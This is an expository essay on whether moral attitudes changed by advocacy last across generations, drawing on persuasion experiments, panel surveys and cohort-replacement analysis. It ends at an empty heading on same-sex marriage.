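# Whether moral attitudes changed by advocacy persist across generations

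## What it means for a moral change to last

Social movements try to change what people regard as right and wrong. Campaigners in Britain and the United States turned opinion against slavery, won women the vote and made cruelty to animals disreputable. Later campaigners have argued for same-sex marriage and better treatment of farm animals. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied whether the new attitudes spread, hold steady or fade once a campaign is over and the people it persuaded grow old and die.

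Some advocates are trying to change attitudes that may not matter for decades, so their work has a point only if the changes last. For example, people now campaign for moral concern toward digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences or interests of their own, if such systems are possible. In Caviola and Saad's survey for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert gave even odds that one would exist by 2050. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the hope behind such work, which is that altruists change social values now and the changes "might propagate forward" until they affect how a later society uses its resources. Christiano thought this was far-fetched, and undesirable even if it could be done.

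### Terms

A moral attitude is a judgement that something is right or wrong, rather than a matter of taste or self-interest. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), a review by Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, reports that people tend to see their moral attitudes as universally and objectively true, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little power to change them. This resistance helps a campaigner's view last once someone holds it, but it makes opposing views just as hard to change.

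An advocacy-driven change is a shift in moral attitudes that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without deliberate efforts to bring it about. This definition excludes people losing their taste for veal because the price has doubled. It also excludes a shift in moral attitudes that rising prosperity would have produced in the same year anyway.

Many campaigns try to change the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter for their own sake. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) argues that advocates should widen the circle for the sake of the far future. It counts the circle as expanded if a community now gives more consideration to a number of entities that it used to give less than full consideration, whether or not the community was right to do so. It also separates the attitudinal circle, which people report, from the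 behavioural circle, which their choices imply. The two can differ widely. Around 87 per cent of American adults believe that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet about 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of self-described vegetarians has stayed at 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. Circles can also shrink. Some societies now give less weight than they once did to the wishes of dead ancestors, and some Roman philosophers discussed natural rights for all animals, while later philosophers left animals out.

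Writers on digital minds disagree about what to count. Caviola and Saad asked their experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, open-ended interaction with an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these but not all, and Shiller leaves open whether it experiences anything. This definition has an advantage for studying attitudes, because the public will react to how such systems look and behave long before anyone settles whether they feel.

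A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years. The demographer Norman Ryder based a theory of social change on the fact that a society outlives all its members while new cohorts keep arriving. According to the abstract of *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985), each new cohort may "pose a threat to stability" but also creates an opportunity for transformation. A period effect, by contrast, is an influence of the times on people of all ages. Pew Research Center's *The Whys and Hows of Generations Research* (2015) gives American examples that lasted for very different lengths of time. Trust in government fell sharply across generations around the time of Watergate and the end of the Vietnam War, and it has never regained its earlier level. The attacks of September 11, 2001 left a lasting concern with terrorism, but the accompanying burst of patriotism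 and unity soon disappeared.

People may also change their views as they grow older, whatever their cohort. A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and cohort. If young people are kinder to animals than old people, the difference could be a lasting feature of their cohort or could disappear as they age. Even decades of surveys don't fully solve the problem because, as Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* explains, any two of age, survey date and birth year determine the third. For example, anyone aged 50 in 2016 was born around 1966. Analysts therefore have to make assumptions to separate the effects of the three.

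### A lasting attitude and a lasting difference

A new attitude can last even if the advocates' effect on it does not. Suppose two towns, Aston and Birley, are alike in every way that matters, and 30 per cent of adults in each think it wrong to keep hens in cages. Campaigners work in Aston for a year and raise the figure there to 40 per cent, while nobody campaigns in Birley, so the campaign has made a difference of 10 percentage points. Thirty years later, television documentaries and a cheap substitute for eggs have raised the figure to 70 per cent in both towns. A historian who looked only at Aston would call the campaign a lasting success, but Birley has reached the same figure without one, so the difference made by the campaign has fallen to zero.

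Suppose instead that hard times had come, and that after thirty years opposition to cages stood at 25 per cent in Aston and 15 per cent in Birley. Fewer people in Aston would oppose cages than before the campaigners came, but the full 10-point difference between the towns would remain.

A change caused by advocacy persists if that difference survives over time. Measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the campaign, which researchers cannot observe. They have to find a stand-in for Birley, perhaps a similar place or group of people, that the campaign did not affect. If Aston's converts made the documentaries, Birley no longer shows what would have happened without those converts, and the gap between the towns understates their influence.

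MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, keep the same two things apart with a formula for the value that an event adds to the world. Significance is the average value per unit of time that some state of affairs contributes during the extra time due to the event. Persistence, in their usage, is the time *T* for which the state lasts. Contingency is Δ*T*/*T*, the fraction of that time which exists only because of the event. It equals 1 if the state would never have come about otherwise and 0 if the event made no difference to its duration. The change in value is the product:

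Δ*V* = significance × persistence × contingency

Apply this to the towns that both ended at 70 per cent. Say that a majority against cages formed in Aston ten years after the campaign and in Birley twenty years after it, and that both majorities dissolve on the same day, a century after Aston's began. The attitude's persistence in Aston is 100 years, which sounds impressive, but its contingency is 10/100, or 0.1. The campaigners brought the majority forward by a decade. (The word "persistence" is a trap here: MacAskill and colleagues apply it to the attitude, and their contingency does the work of the comparison with Birley.)

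A decade's head start may be worth having for the hens alive during it, and it could matter far more than that. Anthis and Paez point out that altering the direction of moral change may do much more good than speeding it up, but that speeding it up can also alter its direction if a society's values become fixed at some moment, for instance because an artificial intelligence takes over most decisions. Philosophers use the term "lock-in" for a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. If lock-in had happened during the ten years when Aston had its majority and Birley did not, Aston's temporary lead would have become permanent. A fading difference can therefore still matter, depending on how much of it remains when lock-in happens.

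### A model of the fading difference

A small formula puts numbers on this:

*D*(*t*) = *D*₀ × *r*^(*t*/30)

*D*₀ is the initial difference in percentage points, *t* is the number of years since, and *r* is the retention rate, the share of the difference that remains after one generation. Thirty years is a reasonable round figure for a generation. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites a direct estimate of 26 to 30 years for the long-run human average, and puts the mean age of parents in the United Kingdom at 32 for fathers and 29 for mothers.

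For a campaign that begins with a difference of 10 points, three retention rates give these results:

| Retention rate | After 30 years | After 60 years | After 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

At *r* = 0.5, grandchildren keep a quarter of the original difference. *Can we influence the values of our descendants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the same fraction, but only as a question posed before looking for studies that might answer it. At *r* = 0.7, the difference takes about 58 years to halve, and at *r* = 0.9, nearly 200.

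For an advocate with a distant date in mind, the retention rate soon matters more than the size of the first success. To have 5 points left after 90 years, a campaign with *r* = 0.5 must start with a difference of 40 points, while one with *r* = 0.7 needs fewer than 15. Unfortunately, a high *r* may tend to come with a low *D*₀. Overcoming Bias' *Moral legacy myths* argues that if moral opinions are unusually stable, they should also be unusually hard for any one action to change.

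A retention rate above 1 means that the difference grows after the campaign has ended, as it might if converts persuade their neighbours. Such growth slows as fewer people are left to persuade, and it must eventually stop. If 60 per cent of people would have held the view anyway, the campaign can account for at most the other 40 percentage points. That maximum falls when the view is also gaining ground without the campaign's help. Once 95 per cent of Birley opposes cages, Aston can be at most 5 points ahead, so the difference shrinks as Birley catches up, even if nobody in Aston has gone back to their old view.

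Real decay also doesn't have to follow a smooth curve. American opinion on legalising marijuana, which is only partly a moral question, is an example. In Pew Research Center's figures, 43 per cent of Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964) favoured legalisation in 1973, against 16 per cent of the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945), a gap of 27 points. By 1990, after a decade of hard-line drug policy under Presidents Reagan and Bush, the figures were 17 and 14 per cent, a gap of 3 points. Fitting the formula to those two gaps gives a prediction of about a tenth of a point for 2015. The actual gap that year was 21 points, with 50 per cent of Boomers and 29 per cent of Silents in favour. This was a difference between cohorts, and researchers have not traced it to a campaign, but it suggests that a change produced by advocacy may also return after almost vanishing from the polls.

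It can also lie dormant for much longer. *Time-varying persistence*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, describes work on Greek prefectures where German troops massacred civilians in the Second World War. Before the Greek debt crisis, car sales there showed no lingering hostility to Germany. When the crisis brought the two governments into conflict, sales of German cars fell further in those prefectures than elsewhere. The post also reports a study which found that the Ukrainian communities that suffered most in Stalin's famine were more opposed to Moscow than others when Moscow was weak and less opposed when it was strong. The formula cannot reproduce this change of sign with any positive value of *r*.

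The formula is an accounting tool, and the three retention rates are illustrations. Nobody has measured a general retention rate. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, reviewed seven papers on the effects of events long past and concluded that it is still unclear whether such effects usually stay constant, fade or grow.

### How a change reaches later generations

A single retention rate combines several separate ways a moral change can fail to last. First, persuaded people may return to their old view within months, before they can pass the new one to the next generation. Seeing an attitude as moral may help people keep it. Luttrell and Togans (2020) found that attitudes people saw as moral were more stable over time, even after controlling for the attitudes' certainty and importance, although the effect varied by topic.

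The attitude also has to reach the young. Suppose that after thirty years half of all adults are newcomers, and that every convert in Aston keeps the new view for life but none passes it on to anyone younger. The 10-point difference falls to 5 points after thirty years, as it would at a steady retention rate of 0.5. After sixty years, a steady rate would leave 2.5 points, but here nearly all the converts are dead and the difference is nearly gone. We can't distinguish these two cases using evidence from the first thirty years, and most studies of campaigns cover far less time than that.

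Finally, for a moral change to last, both converts and their successors have to keep the attitude in circumstances the campaigners did not foresee, such as a war, a recession or a government with different views. For attitudes toward digital minds, that circumstance could be the arrival of such systems. People who formed their views when the systems were imaginary would then have to deal with real ones, perhaps as companions or as competitors for their jobs.

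## How long a changed mind stays changed within one life

Experimenters can observe people returning to their old views. They try to persuade a randomly chosen group, while a similar group hears about something else or gets no message. They question both groups again later. The second group serves as the comparison, as Birley did for Aston.

### Experiments that went back

The effect of political advertising can wear off within a week. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, describe an experiment with about $2 million of advertising for Rick Perry's re-election campaign as governor of Texas. They randomly chose the week the advertisements started in each of 18 media markets and polled voters daily. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that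 promotes randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

In an observational study, *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential race to the advertisements shown in each person's area. They estimated that the effect of an advertisement had a half-life of about four days, and of one or two days in the 2006 races for governor and Congress. Depending on the curve they fitted, 5 to 10 per cent of the presidential effect remained after six weeks, whereas a constant four-day half-life would leave less than a tenth of one per cent. Their explanation is that most people answer a pollster from whatever they happen to remember, while a few judge a message as they hear it and may remember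 that judgment after forgetting the message. They add that even short-lived effects can last as long as the messages keep coming, which might encourage a movement that can fund a long campaign.

In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied an attitude closer to a moral conviction than a preference for one governor over another. Miami-Dade County had banned discrimination against transgender people in December 2014, and local campaigners feared a backlash. Broockman and Kalla recruited 1,825 registered voters to what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned households to a doorstep conversation about either transgender people or recycling. The 501 people who came to the door made up the sample. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged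 them for being different and to relate it to what transgender people go through.

The conversations made voters about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for rating groups. By comparison, Americans warmed to gay men and lesbians by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated voters were still more accepting than the others in the last survey, three months after the conversations, which 385 people answered. At six weeks, Broockman and Kalla also showed both groups an advertisement attacking laws like Miami-Dade's. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the advertisement's effect had gone by the three-month survey, when treated voters were still 0.30 points more supportive of the law on a seven-point scale. This result is less certain than the one about warmth, because the groups didn't differ on the law until the researchers added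 a definition of "transgender" to the question, and the three-month gap was significant only in a one-tailed test.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three larger experiments by the same two researchers, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. They tested which part of the conversation changed attitudes. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who used arguments alone had no detectable effect. Those who also swapped personal stories with voters, and listened without judging them, shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. The two experiments on attitudes towards transgender people found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, the smaller one from telephone conversations. The method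 therefore works on more than one subject, but a single conversation is unlikely to turn an opponent into a supporter.

The effects of written argument can also last, at least on ordinary policy questions. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that an opinion piece moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect persisted for at least a month. Readers' views on issues the piece did not discuss barely changed. The effects of conversations with chatbots seem to fade faster than that, but more slowly than those of advertising. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) resurveyed some of its British participants after a month and found that roughly two fifths of the immediate effect remained.

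Jalil and colleagues studied behaviour, and for a longer period. They gave randomly chosen American college students information about meat and climate change, then tracked about 100,000 of the students' meal choices. They reported in *Nature Food* in 2023 that meat eating fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years. This is impressive for such a cheap intervention. But they tracked meals rather than moral views, and students who switched to meatless meals may keep buying them out of habit.

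None of these follow-ups lasted close to a generation. At a retention rate of 0.5 per generation, a 10-point difference would have shrunk only to 9.94 points after three months, and the students' 5.6 points to 5.2 after three years. Experiments of this length can therefore detect a change that collapses early, but they can't distinguish one that will halve in a generation from one that will never fade.

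### Does the next answer stay or go back?

Panel surveys give a longer view because interviewers ask the same people the same questions over several years. These surveys don't usually reveal what caused a change, but researchers can use them to test whether changes in general last. For example, if a woman says in 2008 that keeping hens in cages is acceptable and in 2010 that it is wrong, her answer in 2012 is evidence of whether her new view has lasted.

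Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two possible answers. In the active updating model, she has moved to a new position and will stay there until something moves her again:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is her answer at time *t* and *v*ₜ is whatever has influenced her since last time. Each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so the 2010 answer is the best guess for 2012 and the 2008 answer adds nothing. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed underlying tendency *U*, formed before the survey began, and the influences of the moment push her off it only briefly:

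*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

Now the two earlier answers are equally good clues to *U*, and the best guess for 2012 is their average. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer from the first two and let the data set the weights:

expected *y*₃ = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

*β* measures how predictable people are overall, and *φ* is the weight on the more recent answer. If *φ* is 0.5, people are returning to a baseline. The closer *φ* is to 1, the more their changes persist.

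Kiley and Vaisey applied this method to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that interviewed three panels of people three times each between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only wavered, about half (129) should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, because the answer that differed from the other two was as likely to be the first as the second. In fact 147 did. From the difference, Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, show evidence of lasting change.

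That is probably an undercount. If the 257 were a mixture of true converts, who all kept their new answer, and waverers, half of whom kept theirs, then 37 would have to be converts for the total who kept it to reach 147. But 37 is still under 2 per cent of the sample, and this question showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 questions, and most estimates of *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6. By their method, less than 1 per cent of people changed lastingly on most questions, and never more than 5 per cent on any. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) checked the result with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 questions. A model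 of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of these sets and a model of active updating in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it. Churchgoing and party membership, also among the exceptions, showed more lasting change than private opinions did. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help to hold such changes in place. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there. Unsurprisingly, confidence in the executive branch changed durably when the president changed. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when party leaders were publicly changing sides.

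Careless or confused answers look exactly like a return to baseline, so they push *φ* toward 0.5 and hide some real change. A shift that moved everybody the same distance would also be hidden, because *α* would absorb it. Vaisey and Kiley partly address this second problem, because a model in which neither individuals nor the national average moved fitted 83 per cent of their data sets acceptably. Small percentages can also add up to a total that would please a campaigner. If 1 per cent of people changed for good every two years, always different people and always in the same direction, 15 per cent would have changed in thirty years.

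The panels don't really contradict the doorstep experiments. The panel interviews were two years apart, so an effect could last four months, as the canvassers' did, and be gone before the next interview. An average shift of 0.08 standard deviations among a few thousand voters would also be too small to detect in a national panel. But anyone who claims that adults persuaded this year will still be persuaded in ten years is claiming an exception to the pattern in the panels, and needs a reason for it.

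### The impressionable years

If adults mostly return to a baseline, the impressionable years hypothesis could explain where it comes from. Under this hypothesis, people are open to lasting influence in adolescence and early adulthood and much less so afterwards. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, describes the supposed process, in which family and friends expose young people to political ideas, the young work out which side they belong to, and from then on they choose and interpret information accordingly. Under a rival hypothesis, increasing persistence, openness declines gradually through life, with no particular age at which it ends.

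Kiley and Vaisey looked for the pattern by estimating *φ* separately for younger and older people. People up to 30 made lasting changes in their views on whether most people can be trusted, whether doctors should let terminal patients die, and whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women, and in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. People over 30 made no lasting changes on these questions that the method could detect. This is what the hypothesis predicts. On government health spending, older people still updated their views, but less than younger people did, which fits the gradual version of the hypothesis better.

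But support for the hypothesis is patchier than its reputation suggests. Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on eight of those older people changed more. One of the eight was about whether ageing parents should live with their children. Perhaps people form opinions on such matters when they have to make a decision, which few have to do in their early twenties. On most questions about abortion, gender and race, even the youngest adults showed little updating. Kiley and Vaisey infer that opinions on these subjects form before 18, which is plausible, but the survey included nobody under 18 and so provides no direct evidence of it.

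### The case for adult change

Four years is a short time in which to detect change in a person's attitudes. Lersch's 2023 study, the main challenge to the settled view, used panels lasting up to 36 years and modelled each person's attitudes as a trajectory that could rise or fall over time. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model was the best fit for 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions was the best fit for 112. Lersch concluded that experiences such as taking on a new role or moving to a new environment can change people permanently at any point in life.

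The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lersch's respondents changed by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Edelmann and colleagues argue that nearly everyone changes a little on nearly everything, so the question should be how much adults change, not whether they do. They took 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, set aside random fluctuation, and calculated how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the survey rather than from differences that already existed. The median was 9 per cent and the maximum 26. The other 91 per cent can't be attributed to childhood alone, because it includes the effects of everything that happened to people before the first interview, which for a pensioner is most of a lifetime.

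Lersch also did not measure the experiences that were supposed to change people's attitudes. Keskintürk tested the effect of such experiences on political views, using panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The study compared people before and after marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement with people who had not gone through the same event. Across 40 measures of political belief, none of the six events had a substantive effect, and the age at which people went through them made no difference. Lersch seems to be right that adults' attitudes drift, but the most direct test of the obvious explanation, that life experiences cause the drift, did not support it.

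### Whom to persuade

If the settled view is right, an advocate who cares about the state of opinion in forty years should spend most of their effort on people under 30, and on some subjects on people under 18. Someone converted at 20 also has many more years to hold the view than someone converted at 60. But a student won over at 18 has a decade of impressionable years left, and is still easy for the other side to persuade back. Reaching people toward the end of that period might therefore be more effective than reaching them at the start, although no experiment has compared the two.

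If Lersch is right, older adults are worth addressing too, but a single effort will do little, because lasting change comes slowly and from circumstances that continue. The exceptions in the American panels also suggest this, since adults made lasting changes when an issue was in the news for years and their own leaders changed position, or when the change involved joining something. An advocate with a middle-aged audience would probably do better to get them into an organisation than just to win the argument. Whether the change lasts matters little for a referendum next month, so even an advertisement whose effect has a half-life of four days may be worth buying.

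## How generational replacement changes a society's morals

In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans thought public libraries should ban communist books. By 2019 about a quarter did, although opinion within each cohort had barely changed. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* attributes the whole shift to population turnover. People born before 1928, 55 per cent of whom had favoured a ban, fell from 49 per cent of those surveyed to none. Millennials, who firmly opposed a ban, rose from none to 36 per cent.

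Ryder, whose essay on cohorts first appeared in 1965, called this turnover "demographic metabolism". Fosse and Winship explain in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023) that it can change a population without changing any one person. Ryder also thought that people change most when they are young, and the panel surveys partly support this.

Sociologists call this process cohort replacement. They distinguish it from intracohort change, in which people already in the population change their minds. Intracohort change can shift a country's attitudes in a few years and can reverse just as fast, while replacement takes a lifetime to finish.

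### Why age, period and cohort are hard to separate

Suppose that surveys in an invented country always find more opposition to caged hens among the young than among the old, and that opposition is rising. If age, period and cohort each have a steady effect on opinion, then, leaving out a constant:

attitude = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Since birth year plus age equals the survey year, this is the same as:

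attitude = (*a* + *p*) × survey year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

Surveys can reveal the two sums in brackets but not *a*, *p* and *c* themselves. Say that *a* + *p* is 0.8 percentage points and *c* − *a* is 0.5. Here are two accounts that fit:

| | Each year of age | Each calendar year | Each later birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort account | 0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Ageing account | −0.5 | +1.3 | 0 |

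In the cohort account, people born later care more about hens throughout their lives. In the ageing account, everyone starts out caring equally and cares less as they age, but social change offsets this decline by making people of all ages care more. The two accounts predict identical survey results, however many years the surveys run.

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship 2019) points out that the problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. Researchers can still detect bends and jumps, such as a cohort that departs from the long-run trend. The sociologist James Davis looked for these in 28 American attitudes and found that people who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than the trend predicted. Outside knowledge can also narrow the range. If we were sure that ageing subtracts between 0 and 0.2 points a year, *c* would have to be between 0.3 and 0.5.

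Fosse and Winship also note that a forecast which extends the existing trends is the same under every account. But an advocate also wants to know what happens when a trend stops. Suppose the campaign caused the period trend, and it ends, so that *p* drops to zero. In the cohort account, the average keeps rising as more caring cohorts replace less caring ones. In the ageing account, young people lose their concern as they grow older, and the average stays about the same, provided the mix of ages doesn't change.

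So it matters whether people become more conservative with age. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, tested this using surveys of 46,510 Americans between 1972 and 2004. In Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, Danigelis reports that more people were changing in a liberal direction than in a conservative one. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) adds that older people, like younger people, had become more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, and that many had started from far more conservative views than the under-40s. This is good evidence that older people's opinions can change, but weaker evidence about ageing itself, because change within a cohort is the age effect plus the period effect (*a* + *p*), and a liberal period effect could have outweighed a conservative age effect.

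### Dividing a shift in two

In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple method for estimating how much of a shift comes from replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, set out the steps. The researcher pools surveys from several years and fits a regression, which finds the best straight-line relationship:

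attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

Then each coefficient is multiplied by the amount its variable changed:

intracohort change = *b*₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)

cohort replacement = *b*₂ × (average birth year in last survey − average birth year in first survey)

In the hen example, opposition rises by 0.8 points a year within cohorts, which adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 points over 20 years. Opposition is also 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. The average adult is four years older at the end of the period, so the average birth year rises by 16 years rather than 20, and replacement adds 0.5 × 16 = 8 points. Replacement therefore explains 8 of the 24 points of total change, or a third.

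The method assumes that opinion changes at a constant rate from year to year and from one birth year to the next, and that every cohort moves at the same pace. It does not separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Kranjac and Wagmiller warn that the replacement part mixes cohort with age and the intracohort part mixes period with age. If the ageing account of the hens were true, period effects would have added 26 points, population ageing would have subtracted 2, and cohort differences would have contributed nothing, but Firebaugh's method would still give 16 and 8.

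Straight lines can also fit badly. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated that, between 1973 and 1991, replacement raised American acceptance of same-sex relationships by 4.8 points and intracohort change lowered it by 4.6. Two large changes can therefore nearly cancel out in the average. But these estimates add up to a rise of 0.2 points, and acceptance actually rose by 3.5, so either the lines fit poorly or the first or last survey was unusual. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* describes an alternative that avoids straight lines by using each group's share of the population and its average opinion.

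*b*₂ compares people of different ages in the same survey, rather than young people with their predecessors at the same age. In the hen example, 30-year-olds in the last survey are 26 points more opposed to cages than 30-year-olds were in the first, because they were born 20 years later (10 points) and answered 20 years later (16 points). Fosse and Winship think Ryder had this same-age comparison in mind, and they advise against using regressions like Firebaugh's to study it. The regression is still a reasonable first step for splitting up a change in the national average.

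None of this arithmetic identifies a cause. Campaigners may have produced some of the 16 points, some of the 8, or neither.

### Which opinions change by replacement

In the United States, moral attitudes change more often through generational replacement than through individuals changing their minds. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016), in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, compared period and cohort effects for 164 questions from the General Social Survey and found that differences between cohorts were especially durable on values and morality. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, found that differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 195 (69 per cent) of 283 measures of opinion and behaviour from the same survey. Gay marriage is a well-known exception, since people of all ages changed their minds about it.

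Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, asked whether some kinds of opinion change through replacement more than others. They took 56 World Values Survey questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question they fitted one model that used only people's birth cohorts and another that also let each cohort's opinion drift over time. Their measure, *τ*, is the variance explained by the first model divided by the variance explained by the second. A *τ* near 1 means that including drift within cohorts explains almost no additional variance. They also asked 802 people in the eight countries how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were rated among the hardest to discuss in most of the countries.

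Attitudes on sensitive topics were more likely to change between cohorts than attitudes on other topics, though they had not changed more overall. A question one standard deviation more sensitive had a *τ* about 0.15 higher. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two possible reasons but can't tell from their data which is right. People may hold such views too deeply to revise them, or may discuss them so rarely that they never learn what others think. Confidence in institutions, by contrast, often changed within cohorts, as confidence in Argentina's courts did around the trials of the military dictatorship.

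The result is suggestive, but the countries studied did not include India, China or any with a Muslim majority. *τ* is also easy to misread as the share of a shift explained by replacement, but the researchers still got a *τ* of 0.72 in an invented case with steep change within every cohort.

Generational replacement also matters outside opinion surveys. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. Of the variation that time could explain, 54.7 per cent was better explained by the author's year of birth than by the year of publication. This share is striking because novelists have professional reasons to keep up with fashion. Authors changed over their careers, but much more slowly as they aged.

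The role of generational replacement varies even among racial attitudes. More than 40 per cent of American adults supported a ban on interracial marriage in 1972, as Kiley and Vaisey note, and three decades later the General Social Survey dropped the question. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey 2023) attributes about 85 per cent of the change in opinion on interracial marriage to replacement. But Hout found that although opposition to housing discrimination rose from the 1918 birth cohort to the 1954 cohort, people born between 1960 and 1996 were no more opposed than those born in 1954. Opposition also grew within all cohorts, by about half a standard deviation over 40 years. Agreement that Black Americans should work their way up "without special favors" hardly changed until about 2014, despite decades of new cohorts.

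New cohorts also differ from old ones in demographic makeup, not only in upbringing. When Hout adjusted for ethnicity, education, immigration and geography, the liberal trends in racial attitudes shrank noticeably. Hout suggests that growing Hispanic and Asian populations reduced average prejudice. Some of the apparent moral change between generations may therefore be due to changes in who lives in the country.

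### After the campaign stops

In a hypothetical country, everyone becomes an adult at 18, dies at 78 and never changes their mind as an adult, and there are equal numbers of people at every age. Thirty per cent of adults think cages are wrong. A ten-year campaign then reaches only people turning 18, and 60 per cent of them come to oppose cages. When the campaign ends, those ten cohorts make up a sixth of all adults, so national opposition has risen to only 35 per cent.

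If later cohorts also enter adulthood at 60 per cent, the average keeps rising by half a point a year. It reaches 50 per cent after thirty years and 60 per cent after fifty, without further campaigning or any adults changing their minds. Over the first generation, the campaign's effect grows from the 5 points a poll would have found on its last day to 20 points, a retention rate of 4.

This depends on the cohorts that turn 18 after the campaign. If they go back to 30 per cent, the national figure stays at 35 for fifty years, then falls to 30 over the next ten as the campaign's cohorts die. A gap between young and old therefore points to future change only if the next cohorts resemble the young, which requires someone or something to keep teaching them the new view. Where that happens, the change is unusually predictable. *Demographic Metabolism*, an essay on how societies change, argues that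 standard population models can project the effects of cohort replacement.

Generational replacement also eventually stops changing average opinion. Hout found that 62 per cent of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong in the early 1970s, while 51 per cent of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Cohorts barely changed their views afterwards, and later cohorts held much the same view as the one born in 1954. The average could therefore keep moving while the oldest cohorts were dying, but not after they had gone. Opinion on whether men should be the breadwinners showed a similar pattern across cohorts, with little difference among people born after 1967.

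Replacement can just as easily undo a moral change. Suppose that 60 per cent of adults of every age in the invented country oppose cages, but only 40 per cent of each new cohort does. After ten years the national figure is still almost 57 per cent, a fall that a pollster might attribute to chance. It reaches 50 per cent after thirty years and 40 per cent after sixty, although nobody who opposed cages has stopped opposing them. Americans' attachment to political parties, which isn't a moral attitude, has followed this pattern. Fosse and Winship found that it strengthens until people are about 65 but has weakened from one cohort to the next. Support for free speech shows small signs of the same pattern. Hout found millennials slightly less willing than earlier cohorts to defend a racist's right to speak. A movement can get early warning of a reversal by tracking the views of people entering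 adulthood, since the national average will hardly move for years.

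## Same-sex marriage: a fast shift and its partial reversal

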